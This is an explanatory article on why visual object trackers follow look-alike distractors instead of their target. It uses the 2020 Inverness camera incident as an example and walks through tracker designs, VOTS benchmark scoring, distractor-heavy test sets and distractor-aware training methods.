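# Why perceptual AI systems follow look-alike distractors instead of their intended target

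## What a visual tracker does and what a distractor is

Visual object tracking is the computer vision task of following one particular object through a video. Somebody marks the object, called the target, in the first frame, and a program called a tracker has to find it in every later frame. Self-driving cars, robots, surveillance systems and sports cameras all rely on tracking. A distractor is anything else in view that resembles the target closely enough for the tracker to confuse the two. A common failure is for the tracker to switch to a distractor and keep following it while still reporting that it has the target.

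During a Scottish football match between Inverness Caledonian Thistle and Ayr United on 24 October 2020, an unmanned camera kept leaving the ball to follow a linesman's bald head. The date comes from *Incident 80* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. Covid rules kept the crowd out, so supporters were watching the camera's stream at home. The company Pixellot made the camera, and Inverness had promised "in-built, AI, ball-tracking technology" in an announcement quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI camera system hilariously confuses bald head for football during match streaming*.

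Accounts differ on how serious the problem was. According to the Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head*, viewers missed the build-up to Ayr's goal, the commentator apologised, and one supporter complained of seeing the ball for only half the match. The league admitted to "a few brief instances of wandering cameras". STV News' *Camera confuses linesman’s bald head for ball during match* (2020) reports that the camera followed the head "intermittently", which suggests that it repeatedly lost the ball and found it again.

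Pixellot told STV that it knew about the problem with the linesman and was working on it for the next game. It gave The Verge a fuller explanation, which *AI's Confusion Over a Bald Head* (Forziati, 2020) reports. The linesman's head looked like the ball, and the camera angle made the head appear to be inside the pitch. The match ball was yellow, which added to the confusion. Pixellot said it fixed the error shortly after the game.

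That explanation is useful because it involves position and expectation as well as resemblance. A head that appeared to be in the stands might have been easy to rule out. The Courier described the camera as programmed to stay on a light-coloured ball. If that is right, a scalp in the autumn sun may have fitted the description better than the yellow ball did.

The stakes in Inverness were low, but nobody was at the camera to correct it, so the AI Incident Database rates the system's autonomy as high. In an interview with SVG (2025), a sports-video trade outlet, Pixellot said more than 40,000 such cameras were in use, each with three lenses that cover the whole field and software that follows the play and zooms.

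### The task

The Inverness camera presumably learned what balls look like in general, since the AI Incident Database lists tagged football footage among the camera's data. The trackers in most research, by contrast, usually get one example of one object, which can be anything. *Rethinking Generic Object Tracking Toward Human-Level Perceptual Intelligence* (Chen, 2026) describes this setting as particularly strict because the object's category isn't fixed in advance and may not have appeared in training, and the video arrives as a stream, so the tracker cannot look ahead.

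The VOT initiative, which runs the field's best-known annual contest, has defined the task precisely. *The First Visual Object Tracking Segmentation VOTS2023 Challenge Results* (Kristan, Matas and colleagues, 2023) describes a tracker that receives a mask for each target in the first frame. A mask is the exact set of pixels that the target covers, whereas many other benchmarks use a bounding box, a plain rectangle. For every later frame, the tracker must return either a new mask or the label "not present". The 2025 contest kept this setup (Kristan, Matas and colleagues, 2025, *The Third Visual Object Tracking Segmentation VOTS2025 Challenge Results*).

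The "not present" label is used often, because 168 of the 341 targets in the 2023 dataset left the field of view at least once and came back. Some targets are only parts of things, such as a hand, a foot or a hat.

The first frame gives a tracker little information about its target. A mask around a runner in a red vest marks which pixels belong to the target in that frame, but it doesn't show whether the vest, face, way of running or position on the track identifies the runner. The tracker's designers have to determine that some other way, mostly through training. Footage of two runners in the same vest tests how well they did.

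### One frame, step by step

*Understanding and Diagnosing Visual Tracking Systems* (2015) splits a tracker into parts, and the division is still useful. A motion model proposes candidate regions where the target might be. A feature extractor turns each region into numbers. An observation model scores how likely each candidate is to be the target, and a model updater determines whether and how often to revise the observation model.

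Bertinetto, Valmadre and colleagues (2016) built SiamFC, a tracker that uses a very simple version of this loop, in *Fully-Convolutional Siamese Networks for Object Tracking*. It is old and performs far below the best current trackers, but every step is easy to see.

SiamFC crops the target from the first frame with some margin around it and scales the crop to 127 by 127 pixels. This image patch is called the template. A neural network converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar image regions get similar lists. The embedding is arranged as a 6-by-6 grid with 128 numbers in each cell. SiamFC computes it once and keeps it for the whole video. A tracker's target description is whatever it stores to recognise the target, and SiamFC's consists only of this embedding.

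Then a new frame arrives:

1. The tracker crops a search region, centred on the place where it last put the target and about four times the target's size. For a target 40 pixels square, that means a region about 160 pixels square. Anything outside it plays no part in the decision.
2. It scales the region to 255 by 255 pixels and runs the same network on it, which gives a larger grid of 22 by 22 cells.
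3. It slides the small grid over the large one. At each of the 17 × 17 = 289 possible positions it multiplies the numbers that lie on top of each other and adds up the products. A high sum means a close match.
4. It adds a smooth bump, highest in the middle, to the resulting map of scores. This favours positions near the last one, on the assumption that objects seldom jump.
5. It takes the position with the highest score. The distance of that position from the centre of the map, times eight (one step on the map corresponds to eight pixels of the scaled region), gives the target's movement since the last frame.

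In the paper's notation, the comparison is f(z, x) = φ(z) ∗ φ(x) + b, where z is the template, x is the search region, φ is the network, ∗ is the sliding comparison and b is a constant. SiamFC also repeats the search at five slightly different scales, in case the target has grown or shrunk.

Many trackers add a sixth step, updating the target description with what they have just found, but SiamFC does not. Bertinetto and colleagues tried simple ways of blending in new appearances and found little gain.

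The tracker picks the region that scores higher than the other 288, but none of these steps checks whether that region shows the same individual object. A score map always has a highest point, so SiamFC returns a location even when the target is hidden behind a wall. If a look-alike is standing in front of the wall, SiamFC will probably pick the look-alike.

The loop also makes a wrong choice hard to undo, because the next search region is centred on whatever the tracker has just chosen. If that is a distractor, the bump in step 4 favours it, and the real target may soon be outside the crop.

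### Two kinds of distractor

*Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič, 2025) divides distractors into external and internal ones. An external distractor is a separate object near the target that looks like it, such as another zebra in the herd or another player in the same kit. When the target is only part of an object, an internal distractor is a similar part of the same object. If the target is one hand, the other hand is an internal distractor.

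Videnović and colleagues judge that internal distractors mostly make the estimated location less accurate. External distractors do more damage, most of all when the target leaves the frame for a while and returns. By then the tracker has often moved to the look-alike, and it frequently never goes back.

An object is a distractor only relative to a chosen target. *DISTRACT* (2026), a study of trackers that take a written description along with the video, defines each test case as an ordered pair (T, D) of different objects that are visible together, where T is the object the tracker starts on and D is the distractor. Reversing the pair leaves the video unchanged but makes every correct answer wrong. If there are two similar sheep in a field, only the mark in the first frame makes one of them the target. A tracker could describe both sheep perfectly and still follow the wrong one, so more accurate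 perception does not fully solve the problem.

### Four ways to fail

While the target is visible, a tracker can go wrong in four ways that are worth keeping apart:

- An imprecise outline. The mask overlaps the target but fits it badly, perhaps missing a leg or spilling onto a neighbour. Kristan and colleagues still count such a frame as successfully tracked in their measure of robustness, where any overlap is enough.
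- Drift to the background. Drift means that the reported location leaves the target while the tracker still reports the target as present. Here the location ends up on a patch of grass or wall.
- An identity switch. This is drift in which the tracker takes up another object of the same kind and follows it.
- A false report of absence. The target is in plain view and the tracker returns "not present".

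Following the linesman's head was drift onto a distractor, which falls between two of these. The head was a definite object that the camera kept following, unlike a patch of grass, but "identity switch" does not quite fit because a head and a ball are different kinds of thing.

An identity switch is probably the worst of the four for anyone who depends on the output, because nothing in the result looks wrong. The tracker still returns a clean outline of a plausible object that moves plausibly. With a false absence, the user can at least see that something needs attention.

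In the standard contest rules, Kristan and colleagues count both drift to the background and drift to another target as failed tracking and combine them in one error rate. A tracker's score can therefore show how often it drifted, but not how often a look-alike was the cause.

A tracker can also make the mistake of reporting a location when the target really has gone. It may well report the location of a look-alike that is still in view.

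### The main families of tracker

Trackers differ most in what they store as the target description and in whether they change it as the video goes on.

Siamese trackers, typified by SiamFC, store a template from the first frame and compare it with each search region. They are called Siamese because one network processes both images. They are fast because they don't learn during the video. According to Videnović and colleagues, they have trouble telling the target from similar things around it. *SwiTrack* (2025) adds that relying on a static template makes them vulnerable when the target's pose or the lighting changes greatly.

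Another family of trackers trains a classifier during the video to separate this target from this background. The learned weights serve as the target description and can, in principle, account for a particular distractor. *Segment Anything with Motion, Geometry, and Semantic Adaptation* (2026) gives DiMP as the example of a tracker that learns a target-specific classifier. Early versions, which fine-tuned whole networks during the video, were slow.

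Transformer trackers replace the sliding comparison with attention, which lets every part of one image influence how the network represents every part of the other. Some keep the first template throughout, while others update it with their own recent predictions and so depend on those predictions being correct.

Memory-based segmentation models now dominate visual tracking. They store several past frames with the masks they produced for them, and label the pixels of a new frame by comparing it with these. The best known is SAM 2 (Segment Anything Model 2), which keeps the marked first frame and the six most recent ones. Its successor, SAM 3, inherited the tracker design. *SAM3RL* (Čížek, Straka and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92% of the trackers submitted to the 2026 VOTS challenge came from the SAM family.

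Since a stored frame contains the surroundings as well as the target, such a model has at least some record of what is not the target. This has helped, but Čížek and colleagues still list distractors among the main causes of tracking failure, along with occlusion, fast motion and changes of appearance. Chen attributes much of the problem to matching by appearance, because distractors easily cause drift when a tracker relies mainly on appearance and cannot discriminate finely enough.

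The problem has persisted through several changes in tracker design, and three questions apply to all of these designs. How does a description of the target come to fit another object better than the one it was made from? Can a tracker detect drift as it happens if it has to rely on the same scores that led it to the distractor? What would a specification of the target have to include, beyond an outline in a single frame, to rule out a look-alike?

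## How often trackers follow the wrong object, and how it is measured

The drift-rate error from the VOT contests is the closest measure of how often trackers follow look-alikes, although it also includes drift to the background. It is the share of frames with a visible target in which the tracker reports a location that misses the target completely. The 2023 winner had a rate of about 7%, while 20 of the other 46 trackers had rates of 25% or more. The 2024 winner's rate was about 4%.

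A tracker can lower its percentage by returning "not present" whenever its best match is weak, so knowing how the organisers calculate the scores helps in interpreting them.

### The five outcomes

Kristan and colleagues sort frames into five outcomes, according to whether the target is visible and what the tracker returns. The table below shows these outcomes for an invented video in which a tracker has to follow one runner. The video has 100 frames, not counting the first, and the runner is out of the picture in 20 of them.

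| Runner | Tracker returns | Outcome | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | a mask that overlaps the runner | tracked | 60 |
| visible | a mask somewhere else | drift | 12 |
| visible | "not present" | false absence | 8 |
| absent | a mask | false presence | 6 |
| absent | "not present" | correct absence | 14 |

The contest scores follow from these counts:

- Robustness is the share of visible frames in which the tracker has the target: 60/80 = 0.75.
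- Drift-rate error (DRE) is the share of visible frames with drift: 12/80 = 0.15.
- Not-reported error (NRE) is the share of visible frames with a false absence: 8/80 = 0.10.
- Absence-detection quality (ADQ) is the share of absent frames in which the tracker correctly returns "not present": 14/20 = 0.70.
- Accuracy is the average IoU over the tracked frames. IoU, or intersection over union, is the overlap of the predicted and true masks divided by their combined area. Suppose it averages 0.80 here.
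- Tracking quality (Q), the score that decides the contest, is the average over all 100 frames. A tracked frame earns its IoU, a correct absence earns 1 and everything else earns 0, which gives (60 × 0.80 + 14)/100 = 0.62.

A tracker's score for a whole dataset is Q = (1/N) Σₛ [1/(TₛNₛ)] Σᵢ Σₙ oₛᵢₙ, where N is the number of videos, Tₛ and Nₛ are the numbers of targets and frames in video s, and oₛᵢₙ is the tracker's score for target i in frame n of that video. Every video has the same weight, so a mistake lasting half of the shortest video (63 frames) lowers Q as much as one lasting half of the longest (10,700 frames).

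In the example, the tracker returned a wrong location in 18 frames, but DRE includes only the 12 in which the runner was visible. The other six lower ADQ instead. If the runner leaves the picture and the tracker follows a teammate, DRE doesn't rise until the runner comes back.

Counting any overlap as tracking also hides some mistakes. If a mask drawn around the teammate also covers a sliver of the runner's arm, it counts as a success for robustness, although it adds almost nothing to Q.

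### Trackers that never report absence

Four of the 47 trackers in the 2023 results of Kristan and colleagues illustrate how differently trackers fail:

| Tracker | Q | Robustness | DRE | NRE | ADQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMAOT (winner) | 0.636 | 0.795 | 0.066 | 0.139 | 0.731 |
| DMNet | 0.578 | 0.861 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.560 |
| MixFormer | 0.499 | 0.736 | 0.250 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| SAM Tracker | 0.435 | 0.561 | 0.050 | 0.388 | 0.868 |

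DMAOT and MixFormer lost a visible target about equally often, in 21% and 26% of frames. DMAOT returned "not present" in two thirds of the frames where it lost the target, whereas MixFormer returned a mask in about 95% of the frames where it did. When the target was absent, MixFormer still returned a mask almost 99% of the time.

Robustness, DRE and NRE add up to 1, so if a tracker almost never returns "not present", nearly every failure must be drift. The user gets no warning of these failures, because the tracker still returns a mask in every frame. In the 2023 table, all sixteen trackers with an ADQ below 0.05 drifted in at least 22% of the frames where the target was visible.

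Some trackers probably never return "not present". Eleven trackers have an NRE of exactly 0.013, and eight of them have an ADQ of 0.000. It is unlikely that eleven different trackers made the same number of false reports, so the 0.013 may come from a quirk of the data or the scoring.

Suppose the tracker in the invented video can no longer report absence. In the eight frames where it wrongly reported the runner absent, it now finds the runner four times and drifts four times, with the same accuracy as before. Robustness rises from 0.75 to 0.80, but DRE also rises, from 0.15 to 0.20, ADQ falls to zero, and Q drops from 0.62 to 0.51.

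SAM Tracker had the lowest DRE of all 47 trackers, but it reported a visible target as absent in 39% of frames. A low DRE is therefore weak evidence that a tracker can tell its target from a look-alike, unless its NRE is also low. DMNet comes closer than the winner to combining low DRE with low NRE, but it missed first place partly because it was worse at detecting real absences and drawing outlines.

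Even DMAOT may have returned "not present" too often. Kristan and colleagues suggest that it was perhaps on the target in many of the frames where it did so, in which case a lower threshold for reporting a location would have helped.

### Scores since 2023

The 2024 contest used the same 144 videos, so its results are directly comparable. *The Second Visual Object Tracking Segmentation VOTS2024 Challenge Results*, by Kristan, Matas and colleagues, reports that the winner, S3_Track, had a Q of 0.722, a DRE of 0.041, an NRE of 0.070 and an ADQ of 0.781. The last three were all better than DMAOT's, so S3_Track did not reduce drift simply by reporting more absences.

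Trackers that almost never report the target as absent can still drift at very different rates. Another 2024 entry, swinb_dm_deaot, a relative of DMAOT, had an ADQ of only 0.007, but its DRE was 0.141, far below MixFormer's. A tracker that is good at finding its target will drift less even if it always returns a mask, but it won't report losing the target when it fails.

A DRE of 0.041 could also mean that the tracker briefly slips off the target in most videos, or that it loses the target for good at the start of one video in 25 and is perfect in the rest. Long failures in a few videos seem more likely, because it is hard for a tracker to recover once it follows a look-alike. The organisers also deliberately chose difficult scenes, many with several similar objects, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary footage.

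Trackers do worse when the target changes. A second 2024 contest used videos of changing objects, such as vegetables being cut up and eggs being cracked, and scored only the last quarter of each video. The winner had a Q of 0.544 and a DRE of 0.109. Kristan and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to trackers relying heavily on matching by appearance, which often fails when the appearance changes quickly or several objects look identical.

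The current figures come from Čížek and colleagues, who tested SAM 3 and several modified versions of it on the 2025 and 2026 contests. Unmodified SAM 3 reached a Q of 0.734 on VOTS2025 and 0.664 on VOTS2026. Their version, SAM3RL, learns what past frames to keep in memory and reached 0.769 and 0.700. The 2025 videos are a subset of the 2026 ones, so the videos added in 2026 must be harder on average.

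Their comparison gives only Q for these contests and doesn't separate failures into drift and false absence. A Q of 0.700 could come from a tracker that often follows look-alikes, or from one that stays mostly on target but draws loose outlines and sometimes misses the target when it reappears.

Kristan and colleagues report that the 2025 contest also introduced a real-time version. Frames arrive at 20 per second, and if a tracker is too slow, the contest reuses its previous mask. SAM 3's score fell from 0.734 to 0.691 in this version, and SAM3RL's fell from 0.769 to 0.751. Benchmark scores may therefore overstate how well slow trackers would perform on a robot or a live camera.

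### Why DRE does not isolate look-alikes

Separating drift onto look-alikes from drift onto the background would require labeling the distractors as well as the target in every frame, then counting how often the tracker's mask lands on a distractor.

The VOTS videos already have a median of two marked targets, so the organisers could check how often a tracker moves from one marked object to another. Outsiders could not, because the organisers keep the true masks secret to stop people from tuning trackers to them. The count would also miss switches to unmarked look-alikes.

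### DiDi, a test set full of look-alikes

Another approach is to keep the usual scores but test trackers only on videos with many look-alikes, as Videnović and colleagues did with DiDi (short for "distractor-distilled"). They argue that many videos in established benchmarks have become easy for modern trackers, and that high scores on those videos hide differences between trackers on the hard ones.

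They started with 808 videos from seven existing test sets and filtered them as follows:

1. DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, converted each frame into a grid of feature vectors.
2. They compared every cell of the grid with several vectors taken from inside the true target, using cosine similarity (which is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction), and averaged the results.
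3. They kept the cells above a threshold and divided the number outside the target by the number inside. If the ratio exceeded 0.5, they classed the frame as containing distractors.
4. They kept a video if at least a third of its frames passed.

For example, if 200 cells inside a zebra pass the threshold, the frame needs more than 100 similar cells elsewhere. Roughly half of another zebra of the same size would be enough.

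The filter left 180 videos averaging about 1,500 frames each. Of these, 86 came from LaSOT, a standard benchmark of long videos, and 56 came from UTB-180, a collection of underwater footage. Only four came from GoT-10k, another widely used benchmark.

Videnović and colleagues then ran eleven trackers on DiDi with the VOTS scores:

| Tracker | Q | Robustness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM4SAM | 0.694 | 0.944 | 0.727 |
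| SAMURAI | 0.680 | 0.930 | 0.722 |
| SAM 2.1 | 0.649 | 0.887 | 0.720 |
| SAM2.1Long | 0.646 | 0.883 | 0.719 |
| ODTrack | 0.608 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| Cutie | 0.575 | 0.776 | 0.704 |
| AOT | 0.541 | 0.852 | 0.622 |
| AQATrack | 0.535 | 0.753 | 0.693 |
| SeqTrack | 0.529 | 0.718 | 0.714 |
| KeepTrack | 0.502 | 0.748 | 0.646 |
| TransT | 0.465 | 0.678 | 0.669 |

The top entry is the paper's own tracker, a version of SAM 2.1 with a memory designed for distractors. Most trackers in the table have similar accuracy but differ more in robustness. SeqTrack fits its target about as well as SAM 2.1 does while it is following it, but it follows the target in only 72% of the frames where the target is visible, compared with 89% for SAM 2.1.

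The comparison between ODTrack and SeqTrack is the main evidence that DiDi measures something the older benchmarks miss. Both trackers use the same type of large image network, but ODTrack also has a mechanism for handling distractors. ODTrack leads by 2% on LaSOT, 6% on LaSOT's extension and 4% on GoT-10k, compared with 15% on DiDi.

That is suggestive, but it is only one pair of trackers, and they differ in more than how they handle distractors. KeepTrack, which was built to follow possible distractors explicitly, ranked below SeqTrack, which has no such mechanism. KeepTrack is older, and its weaker network may explain this. Still, the table doesn't show that a distractor mechanism is enough by itself.

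On the 144 videos of the VOTS contest, a version of SeqTrack entered in 2023 scored a Q of 0.587, while a version of ODTrack entered in 2024 scored 0.532. ODTrack was again more robust, at 0.775 against 0.731, but it almost never reported that the target was absent. Its ADQ was 0.010 against SeqTrack's 0.441, which lowered its Q more than its better robustness raised it. Robustness and DRE are therefore more useful than Q for judging how a tracker handles look-alikes.

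DiDi is limited by its filter, which selects videos in which DINOv2 rates other regions as similar to the target. Videnović and colleagues chose this method to keep the selection as independent as possible from the way modern trackers work, but it still depends on one network's measure of similarity. If a tracker confuses two things that DINOv2 separates easily, DiDi may omit videos of them. For example, the filter might not have selected footage of a linesman's head and a football.

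The filter also detects only that similar regions are present. A tracker can fail in a DiDi video because of fast motion or an obstacle, which lowers its score just as following a look-alike would.

Another problem is that DiDi has hand-drawn masks only for the first frame and rectangles for the rest. Rectangles around two zebras standing side by side often overlap even when the zebras don't. Since any overlap counts as tracking, a tracker that follows the wrong zebra can still get credit for robustness. This is most likely in crowded scenes, which are the kind DiDi collects.

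The newest trackers also score very close together on DiDi. Čížek and colleagues tested SAM 3 and six modified versions, and all seven had a Q between 0.708 and 0.720. On VOTS2026, the same seven ranged from 0.630 to 0.700. DiDi was useful for exposing weaknesses in older designs, but it now does little to separate the best trackers.

### MOSEv2 and the 2026 contests

MOSEv2 is a larger and more varied test, with 5,024 videos and 10,074 marked objects. Its videos include crowds, bad weather, camouflage, tiny targets and targets that often disappear. Its main score is the average of two measures, how much the predicted and correct masks overlap and how well their outlines match, and is usually given as a percentage.

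MOSEv2 is much harder than the first version of MOSE. *The 1st Solution for MOSEv1 Challenge on LSVOS 2025* (2025) describes *CGFSeg*, the winning system, which scored 86.37% on the first version. The winner of the 2026 LSVOS (Large-scale Video Object Segmentation) contest scored 70.99% on MOSEv2 by the same measure, and 69.82% by the slightly revised measure used for ranking. The next two teams scored 66.20% and 64.37%.

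*VOS-Agent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 winner, a system built around SAM 3. SAM 3 alone scored 62.49%. The team added a large vision-language model for targets that differ from their neighbours mainly in details such as printed text, a logo or unusual clothing. The model writes a description of the target, looks for it in later frames and, if its answer differs from SAM 3's, judges which of the two candidates fits better. This raised the score to 67.07%. The rest of the improvement came from a separate tracker for tiny targets.

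The gain of 4.6 points roughly indicates how much look-alikes lower SAM 3's score, because the team used the language model only for targets that are easy to confuse with their neighbours. The figure is only rough because the language model may also have helped to find targets that SAM 3 had lost for other reasons, and it probably failed to fix some of the confusions.

Much the same team won the MOSE contest at the 2026 PVUW workshop (Pixel-level Video Understanding in the Wild), also with a system built on SAM 3. In *Advancing Complex Video Object Segmentation via Tracking-Enhanced Prompt*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that SAM 3 is weak on the same two kinds of object: tiny ones and those identified more by their meaning than by their general look. Because the teams overlap, the two papers don't independently confirm each other.

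MOSEv2 also has separate scores for disappearance and reappearance, and the reappearance scores are much lower. SAM 3 alone scored 78.93% on disappearance and 25.31% on reappearance. The full system of Wu and colleagues barely changed the disappearance score (79.12%) but raised the reappearance score to 34.87%. The runner-up scored higher than the winner on disappearance (81.57%) but lower on reappearance (26.88%). This might be the same trade-off as in the VOTS results, where a tracker that readily reports absence also tends to miss a target that is present. A low reappearance score can just as well come from a tracker that switched to a look-alike while the target was gone, and MOSEv2 has no separate score for that either.

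## Why a look-alike can match the target description better than the target

A matching-based tracker measures how similar two image regions are. Two views of the same runner, for instance before and after turning sideways, can differ more than views of two runners in the same kit. The look-alike then gets the higher score even though the matching has worked as designed. How often this happens depends on which differences the embedding preserves, and that depends mostly on training.

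### What training rewards

SiamFC's matching formula, f(z, x) = φ(z) ∗ φ(x) + b, has no term that identifies an individual object, so the network φ has to learn from examples which regions should get similar embeddings.

Bertinetto and colleagues took their examples from 4,417 videos in which people had drawn boxes around objects. Each example takes a template from one frame and a search region, centred on the same object, from another frame of the same video, so the right answer is always in the middle of the score map. Positions within a fixed distance of the centre get the label y = +1, and all others get y = −1.

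For a score v at a position with label y, the loss is

ℓ(y, v) = log(1 + exp(−yv)).

Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over the whole map. A score of 3 gives a loss of 0.05 on the target and 3.05 anywhere else. A second runner in the search region has the label −1, just like the grass, so the loss penalizes confusing the two runners, but only in examples that contain a second runner.

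Training on all 4,417 videos instead of 88 reduced SiamFC's failures on the 2015 VOT benchmark from 183 to 87. SiamFC still had trouble in scenes with several similar objects, where every region that resembled the target's first appearance got a high score. Bertinetto and colleagues suggested this was because SiamFC never updates its target description.

### Object versus background

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Distractor-aware Siamese Networks for Visual Object Tracking*, attribute more of the problem to the training data. In most search regions, nearly everything except the target is plain background such as grass, road or sky. The network can quickly learn to reject these easy negatives, but there are so many that they still dominate the loss.

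Suppose, for example, that there are 50 training pairs, each with 270 negative positions, and that only one pair contains a look-alike, which covers ten positions. The network scores the background at −3, for a loss of 0.049 per position, and the look-alike at +1, for a loss of 1.31 per position. The background then contributes about 655 to the total loss and the look-alike about 13, so the one mistake that matters here accounts for only 2% of the loss. Giving positive and negative positions equal total weight, as SiamFC does, doesn't help, because the imbalance is among the negatives.

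Zhu and colleagues conclude that such a network mostly learns to tell objects from background, and learns much less about telling one object from another. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model picks up a simple rule that works on the training data but differs from the intended one. "Find the thing that stands out and looks roughly right" gives the correct answer whenever a training frame contains one prominent object. It fails when there are two. (Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, can pick up the wrong feature in much the same way.)

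Two observations support this explanation. When the target was one athlete, SiamFC also gave a high score to another athlete in white. SiamRPN, a later Siamese tracker that also predicts a bounding box, could keep giving high scores after its target had left the view because it was tracking some other object. If it had learned what distinguishes its target, or even just the target's category, it should not have given an arbitrary object a high score.

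A more direct test is to change the training data so that the shortcut stops working. Zhu and colleagues added training pairs in which the template and the search region show different objects, so the correct response is a low score everywhere. Some pairs combined objects of different categories, to stop the tracker from jumping to whatever object is visible when the target is hidden. Others combined two objects of the same category, such as two people, which forces the network to use finer details.

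They also added more varied positive pairs. Labelled video covered few categories, so they used still photographs and made two versions of each by shifting, resizing or recolouring it. The resulting tracker, DaSiamRPN, also changes how it compares candidates during the video.

### The example of two runners

Suppose that an embedding has only three numbers. The first is high for a runner in a red vest. The second is positive if the vest has a yellow stripe and negative if it is plain. The third is high for a side view. (The numbers in real embeddings seldom have such tidy meanings.)

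- The target in the first frame has a striped vest and faces the camera: t = (0.98, 0.20, 0).
- The distractor has a plain vest and also faces the camera: d = (0.98, −0.20, 0).
- The target has since turned sideways, which hides part of the stripe: g = (0.80, 0.10, 0.59).

All three vectors have a length of about 1, so multiplying two of them entry by entry and adding the products gives their cosine similarity. The distractor's similarity to t is 0.98 × 0.98 − 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.92. The target's is 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.80, so the tracker switches to the wrong runner.

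The embedding contains the information needed to avoid this, because the second number has opposite signs for the two runners, but that number has little effect on the score. Most of each runner's similarity comes from the red vest, which can't separate them, and the target loses more similarity by turning than the distractor loses by lacking a stripe.

Now suppose the tracker scores candidates along t − d = (0, 0.40, 0). The red vest cancels out, so only the stripe affects the score. The distractor scores −0.08 and the target scores 0.04, so the tracker picks the target.

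The best description of the target therefore depends on what else is in view. On an empty track, t works well. If a runner in a plain vest is nearby, the stripe matters most. If a third runner has the same stripe but a blue vest, the stripe would be useless for telling them apart, and the tracker should use the colour.

Subtracting the whole distractor has a cost, however. Imagine an advertising board beside the track with a yellow line on it, whose embedding is (0, 0.50, 0.87). The table shows how the three candidates score under different descriptions:

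| Description | Target, turned | Distractor | Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.804 | 0.920 | 0.100 |
| t − ½d | 0.422 | 0.420 | 0.150 |
| t − d | 0.040 | −0.080 | 0.200 |

With full subtraction, the board scores higher than both runners, because the features the runners share help separate them from everything else, even though they don't help tell the two apart. Subtracting half of d keeps the board well below the runners and still puts the target ahead of the distractor, but only by 0.002.

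### Subtracting the distractors

DaSiamRPN uses a rule of this kind. In each frame, it takes the best-scoring candidate as the target and stores other candidates whose scores exceed a threshold as distractors. It then re-ranks the candidates that are most similar to the template and picks the candidate p with the highest value of

f(z, p) − α̂ · (average of f(dᵢ, p) over the stored distractors dᵢ).

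Zhu and colleagues set α̂ to 0.5, so the rule subtracts half of the average similarity to the distractors. The rule re-ranks only candidates that already resemble the template, so something like the advertising board would probably never reach this stage. The sliding comparison is linear, so the tracker can subtract the distractors' embeddings from the template once instead of comparing every candidate with every distractor, which helps it run at 160 frames per second.

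They added the changes one at a time and measured the effect on two benchmarks. EAO (expected average overlap) combines accuracy with how often a tracker fails, and AUC (area under the curve) summarises the share of frames that pass at each IoU threshold. Higher scores are better for both.

| Version | VOT2016, EAO | UAV20L, AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN | 0.344 | 45.4 |
| + positive pairs from still images | 0.368 | 47.2 |
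| + negative pairs of different objects | 0.389 | 48.6 |
| + distractor subtraction and updating | 0.411 | 49.8 |
| + wider search after losing the target | not reported | 61.7 |

The negative pairs improved both scores, as the shortcut explanation predicts, but the more varied positive pairs also improved both and gave the largest single gain on VOT2016. The lack of variety in the training objects was apparently at least as much of a problem as the easy negatives. The fourth row is also hard to interpret because that step both subtracts distractors and blends new views of the target into the target's description.

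On UAV20L, a set of long videos filmed from drones, searching a wider area after losing the target helped far more than anything else. Better discrimination can't help if the target is outside the search region.

### Learning the contrast during the video

DaSiamRPN takes a template and corrects it. Bhat, Danelljan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Discriminative Model Prediction for Tracking*, instead built a tracker, DiMP, that learns its target description by contrast from the start. The description is a small filter f, a grid of weights that DiMP slides over the features of each new frame. DiMP chooses the weights to minimise

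L(f) = (1/|S|) Σ ‖r(x ∗ f, c)‖² + ‖λf‖²,

where S is a set of labelled frames from this video, x stands for the features of one frame, c is the target's position in it, and r measures the error in the score map. The last term keeps the weights small.

The error r treats the target and the background differently. Near the target, the score should follow a smooth bump that peaks at the target's centre. In the background, only positive scores count as errors, so a patch of grass that scores below zero adds nothing to the loss. Training can then focus on the regions that still score too high, which are often look-alikes. SiamFC's loss has no such cut-off, so easy background always contributes a little.

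DiMP builds the filter as follows:

1. It crops the first frame to about five times the target's size, so that the crop includes plenty of background, and makes 15 altered copies.
2. A small network proposes a first filter from the target's appearance alone, much as a Siamese tracker would.
3. Ten rounds of optimisation adjust the filter to lower the loss on both target and background.
4. As the video goes on, DiMP adds frames in which it is confident of the target's position. It runs two more rounds every 20 frames, and one extra round whenever a second peak in the score map suggests a distractor.

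In the two-runner example, a filter that started as t would give the second runner a high score. That score would count as an error, and optimisation would reduce the filter's weight on the red vest and increase its weight on the stripe until the error shrank. The red vest would keep some weight because the filter also has to score the target above the grass and the advertising board.

Bhat and colleagues measured how much background information helps by removing the optimisation, which left a filter built from the target alone. On 323 videos from three benchmarks, this filter had an AUC of 58.2%, compared with 63.8% for the full method. These were general videos, so the difference reflects all kinds of background, not only look-alikes.

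On VOT2018, DiMP and SiamRPN++, a strong Siamese tracker with the same type of image network, were about equally accurate while on target, but DiMP failed 34% less often. One would expect this if contrast mainly prevents the tracker from jumping to something else. However, SiamRPN++ scored slightly higher on OTB-100, an older benchmark, at 69.6% against 68.4%.

Later trackers also use a learned contrast. *Know Your Surroundings* (2020) uses DiMP's filter as its appearance model and adds information about the rest of the scene. In *Transforming Model Prediction for Tracking* (2022), a transformer predicts the weights of both the filter and a second model that estimates the target's bounding box.

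All these methods can only learn to reject distractors they have seen. A teammate who runs into view in frame 300 had no influence on a filter built from frame 1. To learn to reject new distractors, the tracker has to keep learning from frames it labels itself, and some of those labels may be wrong.

### People also search by contrast

Human visual search shows a similar effect. In *A theory of optimal feature selection during visual search*, Navalpakkam and Itti (2006) asked four people to find a bar tilted 55 degrees among bars tilted 50 degrees. Occasionally, they instead flashed four bars tilted 50, 55, 60 and 80 degrees for a fifth of a second and asked which was the target. People chose the 60-degree bar significantly more often than the 55-degree target.

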